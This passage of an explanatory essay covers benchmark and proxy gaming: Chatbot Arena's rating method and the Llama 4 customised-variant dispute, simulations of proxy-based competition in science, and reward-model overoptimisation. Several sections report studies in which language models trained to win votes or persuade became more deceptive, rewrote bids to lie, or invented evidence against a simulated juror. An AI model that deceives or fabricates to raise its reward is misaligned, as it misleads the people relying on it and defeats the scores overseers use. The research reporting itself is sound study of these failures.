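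These figures do not give the failure rate on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, and chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Questions about what a picture shows produced 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. A developer could therefore raise the consistency score a good deal by improving vision alone. Google has published only about a fifth of the questions, which makes it harder for developers to train on the rest.

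## Chatbot Arena and the testing of private model variants

An organiser can let the public ask new questions every day instead of hiding existing ones. Chatbot Arena, a website that the research organisation LMSYS launched in 2023, ranks language models this way. Its operators later renamed it LMArena and then, in early 2026, Arena.

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor then votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards. The target is how good a model's answers are for ordinary users, and the proxy is a rating calculated from the votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of these votes, points out that visitors cannot judge a model by its reputation. They also cannot choose which two models appear.

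Developers can train on a fixed test, but they cannot know exactly what visitors to Chatbot Arena will ask next month. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known critique of the site, accepts that this should in principle make the ranking harder to overfit. The site also tries to block bots and limits votes from each internet address.

### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would flatter a model that had mostly faced weak opponents. The operators therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also apply to sports. It gives each model a strength π and assumes that model A beats model B with probability π_A/(π_A + π_B). A program then finds the strengths that best explain all the votes. On the site's scale, a rating R corresponds to a strength of 10^(R/400), so

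P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A has a rating of 1,300 and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25 and A should win about 64% of the time. A's expected win rate is 91% with a gap of 400 points and 51.4% with a gap of 10. These rates depend only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change them.

The method can compare two models that have never been paired, as long as they have had some of the same opponents. It assumes that conditions stay the same, which is doubtful here. Singh and colleagues found that prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that the site retired before this change keeps a rating based mostly on English prompts.

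### Length, formatting and tone

A developer can raise a model's rating by making its answers more appealing without making them more correct. In 2024 some users wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and the Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether presentation explained these rankings by adding four features to the Bradley–Terry calculation: answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases.

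For each feature, the calculation divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal (0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (0.33). The program estimates how much each feature helps an answer win, and then what the ratings would be if all answers had the same style.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, that much extra length is worth about 43 rating points. It would turn an even contest into a 56% chance of winning. Correcting for style changed some ranks considerably:

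| Model | Ordinary rank | Rank after style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

These figures do not show that any developer deliberately made its models wordier. LMSYS also warned that the correction might remove real quality, since an answer's extra length may come from explaining the reasoning.

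Style control corrects only for the features that somebody thought to measure. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added tone and emoji. Very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, as often as a model with a 100-point advantage would win. Emoji made almost no difference once the other features were included. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced an exception for the search ranking, which suggests that style control was by then the default for ordinary chat.

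### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download, in early April 2025. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" in his launch statement, which the software developer and blogger Willison reproduces. That score ranked second, according to the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

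The experimental version differed from the one people could download. In an 8 April statement, quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and said it was adding the downloadable version to the site.

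Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of variants and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the entry "experimental". But readers could not tell from the label that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download. Meta and its critics agreed that the versions differed but disagreed about how much Meta should have disclosed.

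In the published contests, the customised experimental version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Chen and colleagues found that this version fell in the ranking after they corrected for style and tone.

The downloadable model was fairly good but not among the leaders. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th on an index of many benchmarks, out of 101 models at the time of its release. The index and LMArena's ranking measure different things, so 15th place on the first is not directly comparable to second place on the other. Still, the gap suggests inflation if readers take the published score as a measure of the downloadable model. It does not establish reversal, because nobody had shown that customisation made the experimental version less useful.

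### What the 2025 study found

Singh and colleagues published their study later that month. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the site. They began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. They combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025.

The public records left out private tests, in which a developer enters an unreleased model under a code name. To find these, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. Models sometimes answer this wrongly, so the counts are approximate. The researchers attributed 27 private variants to Meta before the release of Llama 4, 10 to Google and none to academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models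 that handle images.

A developer could see how its private variants scored and publish only the best one. It also received the conversations, which show what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models received 29.7% between them. This was partly because the site showed some models far more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for one from the start-up Reka.

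Such data can help a developer prepare because some prompts recur. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. To estimate the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data. They compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site, and GPT-4o judged the results. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

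| Share of training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were highly specific to the site, but the table only partly supports this. Training a model to answer visitors' prompts probably would not teach it many new facts, so its answers could become more useful while its MMLU score stayed flat. A better check would have been to test the model on new, ordinary requests from people who do not use the site.

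### How much private testing can add

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and the error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten such errors averages about 15 points, so publishing only the highest-rated variant adds about 15 points to the rating without improving the model. With 27 variants, the gain would be about 20 points.

When opponents are evenly matched, 1,200 votes give an error of roughly 10 points. Votes cast after release reduce the inflation because they are not subject to the same selection. If the site pools the first 1,200 votes with 2,000 new ones, the 15-point inflation shrinks to about 6 points.

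Cohere tried a small version of this by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, since each was about 20 points either way. But a developer who can publish the higher score gains from this kind of error.

The larger dispute is over variants that differ in quality. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, which is close to the 14 points derived above for equally good variants.

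To produce the simulated gains, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. In Cohere's other experiment, two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1,097 and 1,059. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large, which suggests the smaller standard deviation is possible.

LMArena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. That is right if the goal is to satisfy voters' preferences. Suppose ten variants differ in their appeal to voters with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the measurement error is again 10. The top variant will score about 34 points above the average, and about four-fifths of that advantage will remain however many new votes are collected. Users benefit if the appeal comes from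 correct answers. But if it comes from length and enthusiasm, the developer has selected for the same qualities that Meta's experimental model had, and new votes will not reveal the problem.

### The operators' reply and the new rules

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* allowed anonymous tests of unreleased models. But LMArena promised that a future version would say explicitly that every developer could test several variants, so some developers may not have known they could.

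LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the site and put it at 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because the lower one counts only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models in Singh and colleagues' estimates raises it to 38.6%. LMArena also pointed out that the training experiment used no human votes, so its results might not carry over to the real ranking.

The operators adopted some of the critics' proposals but not the most important one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the rules as of April 2026:

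| Proposal in *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Arena's rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score | Developers see private scores and may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, if the site has capacity |
| List all retired models | Public list |
| Show models in the way that best reduces uncertainty | Mostly equal chances, with more contests for new and leading models |

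Since September 2025, if a developer has tested a model anonymously, the site has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. LMArena had first proposed marking only models from developers with more than ten variants in testing. The label deals with luck in private tests but not with variants chosen for their style.

Arena also closed the loophole that Meta had used. A developer who wants a score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the versions differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the public version.

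Other changes improved the votes themselves. In July 2025 the operators strengthened a filter that limits repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. Two months later they began to exclude people who voted in statistically abnormal ways. In May 2026 they started counting votes from comparisons between two answers inserted into ordinary one-model chats. They found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The rating calculation now corrects for both biases.

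### The ranking in late 2026

Arena now gives each model both a rank and the range of ranks that its margin of error allows. To find a model's best possible rank, Arena counts the models whose lowest plausible rating is above that model's highest plausible rating, then adds one. The range matters because the leading models have similar ratings. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, gives these ratings for 16 to 22 November. The last column applies the formula above.

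| Rank | Model | Rating | Chance that the leader's answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 51% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 | 52% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | 53% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 | 53% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | 1488 | 56% |

Only two points separate the models in seventh to tenth place. Even the 22nd model would win 44% of decisive votes against the leader. Rank alone therefore exaggerates the difference a typical visitor would notice.

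The ranking also agrees poorly with some harder tests. Claude Opus 4.6 joined the site in February and had the same rating in November as Claude Fable 5.2, a much newer model from the same company. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, described above, Fable 5.2 scored 79%, while Opus 4.8, which came out after Opus 4.6, scored 1.5%. Visitors may rarely ask for anything that requires the extra ability, in which case the rating could still measure everyday chat well. Or they may be unable to recognise the ability in an answer, in which case the rating would miss real differences in quality.

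Comparisons across years are harder still, because the voters also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* finds that their standards have risen over time. This need not affect the order of the models, since the same voter judges both answers in a contest. But ratings don't measure how satisfied voters are, so a model can keep its place while people grow less happy with it.

Arena has become a business that depends partly on the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other firms. This gives Arena a reason to keep developers happy, but it is not evidence that payments affect the ranking. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation but not the private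 scores that developers chose to withhold.

The company has also added measures that rely less on which answer people like. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, in July 2026 it introduced a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. A separate ranking for AI agents, introduced in June, uses signs of success such as whether users download the files an agent produces.

Arena had to revise one of these new measures within four months. It was meant to show how well an agent follows a user's directions, but it counted only whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. An agent that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and one that was right the first time got no credit. In September, Arena began scoring every turn it could judge, so agents now gain from avoiding mistakes as well as fixing them.

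## Experiments with agents competing on one proxy

Arena records votes but not how useful each answer turned out to be. Most real contests likewise measure the proxy but not the target. In a computer simulation, the researcher defines both and can track them as agents compete.

The simulation in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) is meant to represent any profession in which people or institutions compete on a score, such as scientists who need publications or hospitals that need patients.

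### A simulated profession

Each of 100 agents has a talent, a level of effort and a *practice angle*, which describes how the agent works. At an angle of 0°, all the effort goes into the proxy. The target lies in a different direction, and the angle g between the two directions shows how good the proxy is. For effort e and practice angle θ,

proxy score = e × cos θ

target value = e × cos(g − θ).

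If g is 0°, the proxy is perfect. At 45°, 71% of the effort aimed purely at the proxy still counts towards the target. At 90°, that effort contributes nothing, and beyond 90° it does harm.

In every round, the agents take turns to adjust their effort, and each weighs three things:

- **Concern for the target.** Agents get some satisfaction from the target value they produce.
- **Competition.** They gain from scoring above a survival threshold and lose from scoring below it, and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains.
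- **Cost.** Effort costs e² divided by talent, so talented agents can work harder.

The strength of competition is the share of agents who fall below the threshold. If it is 90%, only the top tenth are safe. At the end of the round, each loser has a fixed chance of being replaced by a newcomer, who copies the practice angle of a randomly chosen winner with a small random change. In the main version, agents cannot choose their own angle, so the profession's way of working changes only as newcomers replace losers.

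Braganza's main example sets g at 45° and starts the practice angles at random between 0° and 45°. Losers have a 10% chance of removal each round, and each newcomer's angle differs from the winner's by about 2°. The paper lists the information in this proxy as 0.5, but its formula gives 0.71.

Over the first 100 rounds, the average angle moved towards the proxy, and did so faster under stronger competition. About one agent leaves per round when 10% of agents lose, compared with about nine when 90% lose.

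Moderate competition also made agents work harder, which raised both the proxy and the target. The target stopped improving once about 40% of agents were losers, while the proxy kept improving up to about 60%, so an organiser who watched only the proxy would choose too much competition. Beyond that point many agents gave up because reaching the threshold would have taken too much effort. Those who worked mainly for the target were the most likely to give up, even if they were talented. Under mild competition, agents like them put in extra effort to stay above the threshold and contributed the most to the target.

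### Why the corruption stops

Braganza then ran the simulation for 10,000 rounds. The average angle stopped falling before it reached zero. It settled at a similar level whatever the strength of competition, but it reached that level sooner when competition was stronger.

The drift stops because agents care about the target. An agent who works purely for the score finds the work less rewarding and puts in less effort, so an agent who favours the target slightly works harder and can end up with the higher score.

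A simplified version of the model shows where the balance lies. Suppose an extra point of proxy score is always worth k to an agent, and an extra unit of target value is worth s. An agent with talent t then does best with an effort of

e = (t/2) × (s cos(g − θ) + k cos θ).

These are the results for a talent of 10, with g at 45° and both s and k equal to 1:

| Practice angle | Effort | Proxy score | Target value |
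|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 45° | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |

The proxy score peaks at 11.25°, so selection on the score pushes the profession to that angle and no further. In general, the peak is where tan 2θ = s sin g/(k + s cos g). If agents don't care about the target, s is zero and the peak is at 0°, which is complete corruption. If they care twice as much as in the 11.25° case, the peak rises to about 15°. With a worse proxy, less of their effort reaches the target even when they care just as much. Once the profession has settled, only 38% reaches it when g is 90°, compared with 83% when g is 45°.

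Braganza also let agents choose their own practice angle. They settled almost at once, at roughly twice the angle that selection produced. The simplified version of the model gives exactly twice. The angle is larger because agents who can choose weigh the target as well as the score, while selection acts on the score alone. Faster adaptation therefore led to less corruption. This result assumes that agents care about the target and know what serves it. The parameters do not come from any real profession, so the model can explain why a score might settle at a partly corrupted level but cannot predict that level.

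### Laboratories that live by publishing

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, had earlier modelled agents with no such concern to hold them back. The agents are 100 research laboratories that never cheat and never change their methods. Methods spread only because laboratories that publish a lot start new laboratories that copy them.

Each laboratory has a level of effort between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis but no negative ones. In the main runs, laboratories detect 80% of true hypotheses however little effort they make. The model's formulas then give these figures for a single laboratory:

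| Effort | Studies per step | False-positive rate | Papers per step | Share of papers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (the starting level) | 0.63 | 5% | 0.08 | 64% |
| 15 | 0.77 | 20% | 0.20 | 31% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.68 | 12% |

The most careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as one at the starting level. It also makes more true discoveries, 0.08 per step instead of 0.05, because it runs more studies and, in the model, haste never makes it miss a true discovery. This is inflation if the target is the number of true discoveries, but reversal if the target is a literature that readers can trust.

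At each step, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten, and the most successful of them founds a new laboratory. Laboratories last 100 steps on average, so 100 steps can be treated as one generation. Effort collapsed over runs of a million steps, or about 10,000 generations.

That pace depends heavily on how often methods change. Only 1% of new laboratories differed in effort from their parent, usually by about one point. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) used a later version of the model in which every new laboratory differed slightly from its parent, and most runs settled after roughly 100,000 steps, or 1,000 generations. They also say that a step does not stand for any particular length of time, so the models show the direction of change but not how long it would take.

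### What slows the decline

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication slowed the decline in effort, but effort still reached the bottom. This happened even when half of all studies were replications and a failed replication penalized the original laboratory by 100 times the value of a publication. Some careless laboratories avoided the penalty by luck, and they multiplied because the program always let the most successful of ten reproduce.

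In another set of runs, laboratories could inherit a greater or lesser tendency to replicate. Kohrt rebuilt the model from its written description and got a different result for these runs (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023, *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*). The original program contained an error that made this tendency irrelevant to a laboratory's success. In the corrected version, replications grew to nearly 100% of studies by about step 730,000 and then declined. They spread because journals in the model accept every replication, so even a careless one earned credit. Once effort had fallen far enough, careless new research earned more. The false-positive rate still rose to 67%. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction that leaves their conclusions unchanged.

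Funding made more difference. Smaldino and colleagues compared several ways of awarding grants:

| Who gets the grants | What happened to false discoveries |
|---|---|
| Laboratories with the most publications | Rose without check |
| Laboratories chosen at random | Rose more slowly, to the same level |
| Laboratories with the lowest false-positive rate | Stayed low if grants were small |
| A lottery that excludes false-positive rates above 30% | Often 60% lower than in a pure lottery |

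Small grants worked better than large ones because laboratories had to keep qualifying for them, whereas a laboratory that won a large grant early could publish carelessly for a long time. Without funding for rigour, publishing negative results helped only if they earned almost as much credit as positive ones, and peer review helped only if it was almost perfect.

All the successful schemes require the funder to know how often a laboratory is wrong, which is part of the target. Real funders can only estimate that error rate, and Smaldino and colleagues warn that laboratories could game an automated estimate too.

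Evidence from real science suggests that standards have stayed low rather than kept declining. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. The average study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this figure showed no trend over time. Braganza argues that a model in which corruption levels off below its maximum fits these data better than one in which standards keep declining.

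### Does every proxy fail?

John and colleagues extended the argument to biology, economics and machine learning. One of their examples is a scheme paying rat catchers for each tail they handed in. According to a statement from the University of Bonn (2023), people soon saw live rats without tails, presumably left to breed, and some catchers set up rat farms. The university also says that competitive markets can limit such failures.

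Braganza's earlier paper suggests that market competition can help or harm buyers. Companies have to compete for both customers and investors, so prices carry a lot of information about what buyers value. But if people like more sugar than is good for them, food companies gain by adding it and obscuring its health effects, and investors gain by backing those companies.

The journal printed the article with responses from other researchers. One pointed out that mental rules of thumb also rely on proxies without failing this way, perhaps because nobody involved has a conflicting aim. Another argued that two of the biological examples, runaway sexual selection and competition between newborn marsupials, are not failures. A third thought the article understated the problem in universities, where people now inflate each other's scores and outsiders profit from the system.

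### Language models that compete for an audience

The agents in these simulations follow a few equations, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over an audience when selling products, campaigning for election or posting about the news. The title is their name for competitive success achieved by sacrificing safe and honest behaviour.

El and Zou started with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different life stories, who each explained what they thought of the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the message that the majority preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the model to stay truthful.

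The proxy was the share of votes that the trained model won against its untrained version. To look for harm to the target, GPT-4o checked the messages against the original facts. The table gives the results for text feedback, with the published percentages converted into numbers of messages:

| Setting and fault | Model | Votes won | Faulty messages in 1,024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 9, then 13 |
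| | Llama | 55.9% | 23, then 27 |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 58, then 74 |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 52, then 66 |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 17, then 49 |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 80, then 57 |

Some of the faults were small. One sales pitch called a watch case silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. One post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the news report said at least 78.

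The paper's headline figures make the pattern look stronger than it is. They pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The 14% rise is also only about three extra messages in 1,024. For elections, the headline combines one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. The clearest increase was on social media, where Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled. Llama's fell in the same setting, although it also won more votes.

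The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with demographic details such as age and income, the models still gained votes. Misrepresentation in sales rose again, by 18% on average, as did populist language in elections, by 19%. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

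A test with people supports the gain in the proxy. Participants compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, almost exactly the simulated figure. But they could not try the products. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims, which might reduce the deception. The experiment also involved little competition in the usual sense, since each model trained against its own messages, not against a rival that was also adapting.

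### Related experiments in 2026

Two experiments from 2026 test the same idea with different designs. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had language models bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. A simulated client chose the winner from what the bidders said, and an auditor, also a language model, compared their statements with the private facts about what each could deliver. After one session, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. These are averages over six models whose original instructions did not mention deception:

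| | Before the revision | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Turns with a deceptive claim | 48% | 63% |
| Deceptive claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The bidders adapted in one round. Their success rose sixfold while the number of deceptive claims rose by about a tenth, so more frequent lying cannot explain much of the gain. They may have learned to lie more effectively or to write better bids. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but one revision is too few to show stability. When bidders were told to revise their strategy honestly, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract, but the auditor still counted more than five deceptive claims per session.

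In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) removed the rival. Their model played a prosecutor in historical London trials and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. It had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims it invented. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's opinion moved.

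The smaller of two models initially raised a sceptical juror's probability of conviction from 10% to 59%, and after 100 training steps it raised it to 96%. Over the same period, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. A strong enough reward for persuasion can therefore produce this kind of decay without competition. The model invented evidence in nearly every trial after training against the sceptical juror, compared with 73% of trials after training against a neutral one.

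Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's opinion, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication. Training the model to detect false claims did not reliably make it more honest. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by giving the model guidance on acceptable methods and subtracting points for unacceptable ones, so that the reward measured both.

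## Training against a fixed reward model

The simulated prosecutor that learned to invent evidence had no rival. It was trained to raise its score, and the scoring stayed the same throughout training. Developers train chat models in much the same way. They collect people's judgments of the answers from one model, the *policy*, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the policy until its answers score well.

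### From preferences to a policy

To train a reward model, a developer shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt and records which one they prefer. The reward model is usually a language model altered to produce a single number, r, instead of text. A version of the Bradley–Terry formula, which Chatbot Arena also uses, turns two of these numbers into a prediction:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

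Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log P for the answers people chose. Forecasting contests use the same logarithmic score. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The penalty is 0.31 if people preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, outlines what happens next. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

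average reward − λ × KL divergence,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from ordinary answers, and its scores are less trustworthy for unusual ones.

A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward.

Both methods resemble a contest with a fixed scoring rule, where feedback comes repeatedly and whatever scores well survives. In best-of-n sampling, the answers even compete for the highest score, but they all come from one learner, which has no rivals to copy or outguess. In Braganza's simulated profession, the drift towards the proxy stopped partway because the agents cared about the target. Here, the main limits on this drift are the KL penalty and the developer's decision to stop.

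### A large model in place of people

Researchers need a trusted score at every stage to see when training goes wrong, and getting those scores from people would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model that had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for validation.

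The researchers optimised the policy only against a small reward model, but they also tracked the large model's score, called the *gold score*. They scaled the gold score so that the starting policy's answers averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. *Overoptimisation* means training past that peak. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training with human feedback, distinguishes it from overfitting because the fault is in the reward model, and an overoptimised policy can keep scoring well with that model even on new prompts.

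Simple functions of d fit the gold score well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one.

- **Best-of-n sampling:** gold score = d(a − b·d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, a describes the early gains and b describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce them. The reinforcement-learning formula breaks down very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

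The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b·d. Optimising further eventually erases all the gains. Best-of-n sampling gets back to zero at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL divergence. Reinforcement learning gets there at about 2.7 times the peak's d, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

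For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, ten answers per prompt give 83% of the possible gain, and reaching the maximum takes about fifteen times as much computing. Any number of answers between about 30 and 1,000 gives at least 95% of the maximum, so a developer doesn't need to know exactly where the peak is. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million answers per prompt.

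Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the small reward model's own score, which is the only one a developer normally sees.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise. As they grew, b shrank smoothly for both methods, while a hardly changed for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning peak is very sensitive to b. If a is 0.5, for example, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its gold score from 0.68 to 0.90. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In this example, training against the reward model with the lower b could therefore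 run for about 65% more steps before the gold score started to fall.

More preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger reward models did not need noticeably less data than smaller ones to pass this threshold, though Gao and colleagues note that some of OpenAI's other internal results contradict this. Using four times as much data substantially improved the gold score, but training on the same data four times did not.

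"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested only two policy sizes, and size mattered less than the researchers expected. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both.

A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. A developer could have got the same gold score without the penalty by stopping training earlier. In a forum discussion of the paper, Gao, writing as leogao, was less confident in this result than in the others because it was sensitive to the training settings.

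KL divergence is useful for tracking how far one method has optimized, but not for comparing two methods. Best-of-n sampling stays close to the starting policy, with a KL divergence of only 10 even at n = 60,000. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much. Some of that divergence is unrelated to the score. If training made a policy write "however" instead of "but", the KL divergence would rise while the quality of the answers stayed the same. A small, well-aimed change could improve the answers while barely raising the KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small reward model's score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

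The gold model's preferences are correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out an important source of error. Real people may choose an answer that only looks good. leogao describes this as a separate gap between the data and what people want, and thinks it may account for most of the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals. The results therefore show only the damage that comes from imitating the gold model imperfectly.

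### Larger models and more data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Their argument starts from a fact about selection: the best of N normally distributed answers is about σ√(2 log N) better than average, where σ is the standard deviation of quality. A KL divergence of K allows roughly the gain from choosing among e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. The gain is therefore at most

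σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all the answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise this limit and risks overoptimisation.

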